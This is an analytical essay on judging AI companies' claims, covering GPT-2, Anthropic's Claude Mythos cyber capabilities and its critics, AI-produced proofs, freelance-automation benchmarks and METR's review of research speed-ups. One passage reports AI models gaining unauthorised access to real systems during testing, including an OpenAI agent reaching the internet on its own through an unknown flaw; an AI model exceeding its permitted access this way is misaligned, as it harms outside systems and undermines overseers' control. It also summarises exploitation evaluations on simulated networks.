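In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it. The company published a small version but withheld the full one, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It called this an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. Many news outlets left this doubt out of their headlines and called the program too dangerous to release.

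Outsiders could try the small version but couldn't test the claim about the full one. Many AI researchers objected that secrecy kept them from reproducing the work and that the alarm was good publicity. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the full model, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI published the original in November, less than nine months after announcing it, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

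OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 itself seems to have been mistaken. Its more general warning was more accurate, because machine-written spam and impersonation became everyday problems once stronger models arrived. Both sides can therefore cite GPT-2 in their favor. But it is only one case, so critics who cite it as proof that AI companies raise false alarms can't use it to determine whether the next warning is false.

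### The Mythos announcement and its critics

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. It warned that if this ability spread to people who wouldn't use it safely, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

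Eleven organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others received access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic or agreed to, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use. Joining required little of the partners and didn't mean that they endorsed every claim in the announcement.

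Outsiders could check a small part of it. Anthropic described flaws that maintainers had already repaired, such as one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. For flaws still awaiting repair, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from documents describing the flaws. A hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April.

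Independent experts disagreed from the start. That day, the programmer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), which noted that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*. He objected that the testers had turned off a protection that real systems use, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played", though he agreed that the demonstration was a reason to get regulation and technical defences in order.

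The computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 serious flaws. On a well-known security test, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 66.6%, which he considered solid progress and no more. He concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

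Altman made the marketing argument when he called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". He knew the technology well, but he also ran Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, which had made the GPT-2 announcement.

Some of the critics' evidence was weaker than it seemed. Newport cited a finding that eight small, cheap models had spotted one of the flaws Anthropic was proudest of Mythos for finding, and a similar report from the head of Hugging Face. A reader replied that both reports came from the same experiment, by the security company AISLE. AISLE had also given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, while Mythos had to find it in a whole program.

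### What testers and later events showed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos captured it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

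These results support Anthropic more than the critics, but they also support one of Marcus's points. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore said that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. The review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which both Anthropic and its critics had tended to treat as one skill. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into an index. On that index, Mythos was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

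Epoch AI also explains why careful people had disagreed. Some had seen results for an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a stronger version. Others relied on tests that were nearly saturated. The test Newport used, for example, includes some questions too vague to answer, so Epoch AI treats 95% as the highest possible score. Opus has a revised score of 74%, so the largest possible lead over it was 21 points, and Mythos leads by nine.

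The evidence is less favourable for finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But the organisations had just started searching much harder, with free credits to pay for it, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

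The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack…* reports that a newer version of Mythos passed all of AISI's simulations, including one that the model AISI tested first had failed. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testing with Mythos had exposed weaknesses in classified American systems.

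Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some models, including Mythos 5, gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic discovered this when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own. A week later, Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic cases to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent had reached the internet on its own through an unknown flaw.

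Nobody planned these incidents, so they are hard to dismiss as staged demonstrations, and they make it much less plausible that such models are dangerous only in a laboratory. We can't infer from them how often a model would break into a well-defended bank. The companies that admitted the incidents had no obvious reason to want such publicity, though someone convinced by the marketing argument could argue that even admitting them advertises the product's power.

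By November critics had a better argument, which was about what Project Glasswing had achieved. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had been counting since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these figures, mostly from Anthropic's own public ledger:

| Measure, early November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings reported by Anthropic | 37,966 |
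| Findings made public | 7,349 |
| Findings marked as fixed | 217 |
| Findings withdrawn | 419 |
| Officially catalogued flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic | 442 |
| Of those 442, flaws that attackers have used | 2 |

Garrity calls the numbers damning, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) brought them to a wider audience of security professionals. They show that the project has repaired far less than its launch led people to expect. But a real flaw can wait months for a busy volunteer to repair it. The ledger also lists about 1,650 findings as duplicates of flaws that others had already reported. That weakens the case that Mythos was needed, but it suggests that those findings were genuine.

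Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are true, but the curl project's results are the best reason to doubt this. Anthropic's newer scanning service sent curl 34 reports. By November the maintainers had judged 25 of them and rejected 19 (76%) as not being security flaws. Curl's code has unusually few flaws, so the share of true findings is probably higher elsewhere, but curl is the only project for which people outside Anthropic have published their own verdicts.

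The last row of the table is ambiguous. If attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, the rest may have been useless to them, as Garrity suspects, or Anthropic may have told defenders about them first. The April warning applied only if the ability spread, and so far companies have mostly limited their strongest versions to vetted users.

Marcus was therefore right that nobody needed to panic, and Newport was right to ask for independent tests. But Newport also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus tuned for a few benchmarks, which turned out to be wrong. Anthropic was right about exploitation, exaggerated the novelty of finding flaws, and has not yet shown that its precautions prevented a disaster.

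### Mathematical claims

The Mythos dispute lasted for months because few people could use the model. In mathematics, outsiders have settled equally bold claims within days or weeks.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted his post.

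Seven months later OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and confirmed it, though anyone who remembered Weil's post had good reason to be suspicious of the announcement. OpenAI had made both this claim and the earlier false one about Erdős's problems, so readers could not use the company's name to judge which was true.

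Some results are even easier to check. In July somebody used Anthropic's model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a set of polynomial formulas can be run backwards. To check the counterexample, you compute one determinant and show that two different inputs give the same output. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, 2026) notes that it was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to have come from trying possibilities at random.

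Readers need more help to check longer proofs. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but that takes far less time than reading the proof. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found a completely new construction in the proof.

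Later that month OpenAI published a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the human work it relied on. The check established that the theorem was true, but didn't settle how much credit the AI deserved.

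Simon's 1957 prediction of an important theorem came true about sixty years late, or about thirty counting a result in algebra that a program proved in 1996. None of this settles whether AI will surpass people at everything or escape their control, and neither claim has a proof that Lean could check.

### Freelance work and the wider economy

A proof checker can't verify most work, but people can judge whether it was done properly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as design and data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* presents the index as a remedy for research tests that measure isolated skills and provide little evidence about automation. The Decoder reports that the index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, and that human evaluators compare each result with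 a paid professional's work.

| Date | Best AI system | Share of projects done as well as a professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

If all three scores cover 240 projects, AI went from completing 6 of them to completing about 99. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the source of the middle figure, says the newer models also had better "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and check its work. The scores therefore measure whole systems, and not all of the rise comes from more capable models. The last score is from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which gives about 21% for the strongest rival it lists, so the typical leading system is well behind the best.

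In January 2025 Altman expected that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Some sceptics said in October 2025 that an agent that fails 97.5% of freelance projects wasn't ready to do so, and they were right, at least outside programming. But anyone who concluded from the 2.5% success rate that real work was far beyond AI was proved wrong within about a year.

Claims about the economy have fared less well. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), who was chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimates that building data centres has so far raised US gross domestic product by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying rise in the stock market. That gain reflects money spent on AI and is not evidence that AI makes people more productive. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

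Both findings can be true. If AI makes some tasks 20% cheaper, and those tasks account for 5% of the economy's costs, the total saving is 5% × 20%, or 1%. Spread over five years, that is 0.2% a year, which economists would struggle to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs in productivity. Firms also need time to reorganise before they can use a new tool properly. For now, the claim that AI will transform the economy fits none of the four cells.

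### A report that understated progress

Companies don't always exaggerate, so outsiders can't simply mark their claims down. For example, Anthropic understated its own research speed in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR, the independent evaluator, also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic added that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was compatible with 1.97, but a reader could just as well have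 imagined 1.2.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to cross it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but, more cautiously than Cotra, considers it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

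A company might want to stay under a threshold that brings extra duties, or it might not want competitors to know how fast it is moving. It might also have been unsure. It could have been careless too, since METR (2026) had found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey of staff. We can't tell from METR's findings or the report's wording which explanation is right.

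METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the best outside evidence on the question, but the public can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. The main estimate based on test scores was 1.9 times, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

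METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the effects of the different causes add together, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Both may be honest estimates, since someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run.

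AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary is fair, but it leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. News coverage can turn a qualified estimate into a bold claim without any further statement from the company.

### Dated forecasts

Nobody seems to have kept a complete, scored record of what AI company leaders and their critics predicted. The usual measure would be the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely confident mistake. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so Shane Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 will be almost no evidence of his forecasting skill.

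Leaders seldom give probabilities at all. The best one can do is compare some well-known forecasts with events:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI will be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | US hospitals offered a record number of training posts for radiologists in 2025 |
| Elon Musk | 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis by the next year | Tesla had none in 2020 and began a small service in 2025 |
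| Yann LeCun | 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Anthropic reported this share for its own code in September 2026 |

Hinton and Musk expected too much too soon, and LeCun expected too little. Amodei's forecast shows why forecasts are hard to score. If he meant all code everywhere, he was clearly wrong. If he meant code at companies like his own, he may have been basically right, with a date that was too early by a year or less, since the figure for September 2026 doesn't show when Anthropic first passed 90%.

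People who warn about AI can also underestimate it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to The Decoder, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyberattack abilities were doubling every eight months, shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and then saw new models exceed that rate.

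In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put it at 2.3% and AI specialists at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which gives the two groups Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The superforecasters' excellent record in other subjects didn't guarantee accuracy about AI, though one question can't show that sceptical forecasters are generally worse.

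Bets are a good way to track whose predictions were right because both sides have to agree on what would prove them wrong. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, listed ten tasks, including writing a prize-worthy book and making a Nobel-level discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, though he may have accepted a bad bet to make a point.

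### Famous backers and available checks

Simon's promises, Theranos and the genome project all had eminent supporters, so in these cases a famous backer was almost no help in telling true claims from false ones. Checks helped much more. An employee's visit to a pharmacy correctly raised doubts about Theranos years before the trial, and AISI's simulations were a better guide to Mythos than the list of partners or the initial criticism.

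This comparison isn't quite fair to the backers. We know the mathematical proofs are correct because people checked them, so the checks naturally agree with the outcome. It is more useful to compare an early, cheap check with what emerged later, and only the Theranos and Mythos cases allow that. A check also proves nothing if nobody uses it. Thousands of customers could have compared Theranos's results with another laboratory's, and its investors could have paid for that many times over.

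Willingness to be checked may be a better signal than fame. A founder who knows that her machine doesn't work has a stronger reason to keep testers away than one who knows that it does. But refusal is only weak evidence against a claim, because honest companies also have secrets. Anthropic let METR see far more than any rival had shown an outsider, then redacted most of what mattered. It said the details could help competitors speed up, which is plausible but also suits Anthropic's interests.

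A handful of cases can't establish any of this firmly. Even if we drew four true claims and four false ones at random, and all eight had a famous backer, that wouldn't show that fame is worthless as evidence. If only 47% of all false claims had famous backers, there would still be a 5% chance that all four in the sample did (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). If nearly all true claims had them, the likelihood ratio would then be about 2, the same as for the professor whose endorsement nearly doubled the probability of a claim. If the figures for true and false claims were exchanged, the ratio would be about 0.5, and a famous backer would make a claim less likely to be true.

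The real cases are not a random sample, and replacing just one can change the lesson. Moderna was another secretive biotechnology company with star scientists, a valuation in the billions and critics who complained that it published too little. In its 2020 trial of a Covid-19 vaccine, which involved about 30,000 people, 11 of those who received the vaccine developed the disease, compared with 185 of those who received a placebo.
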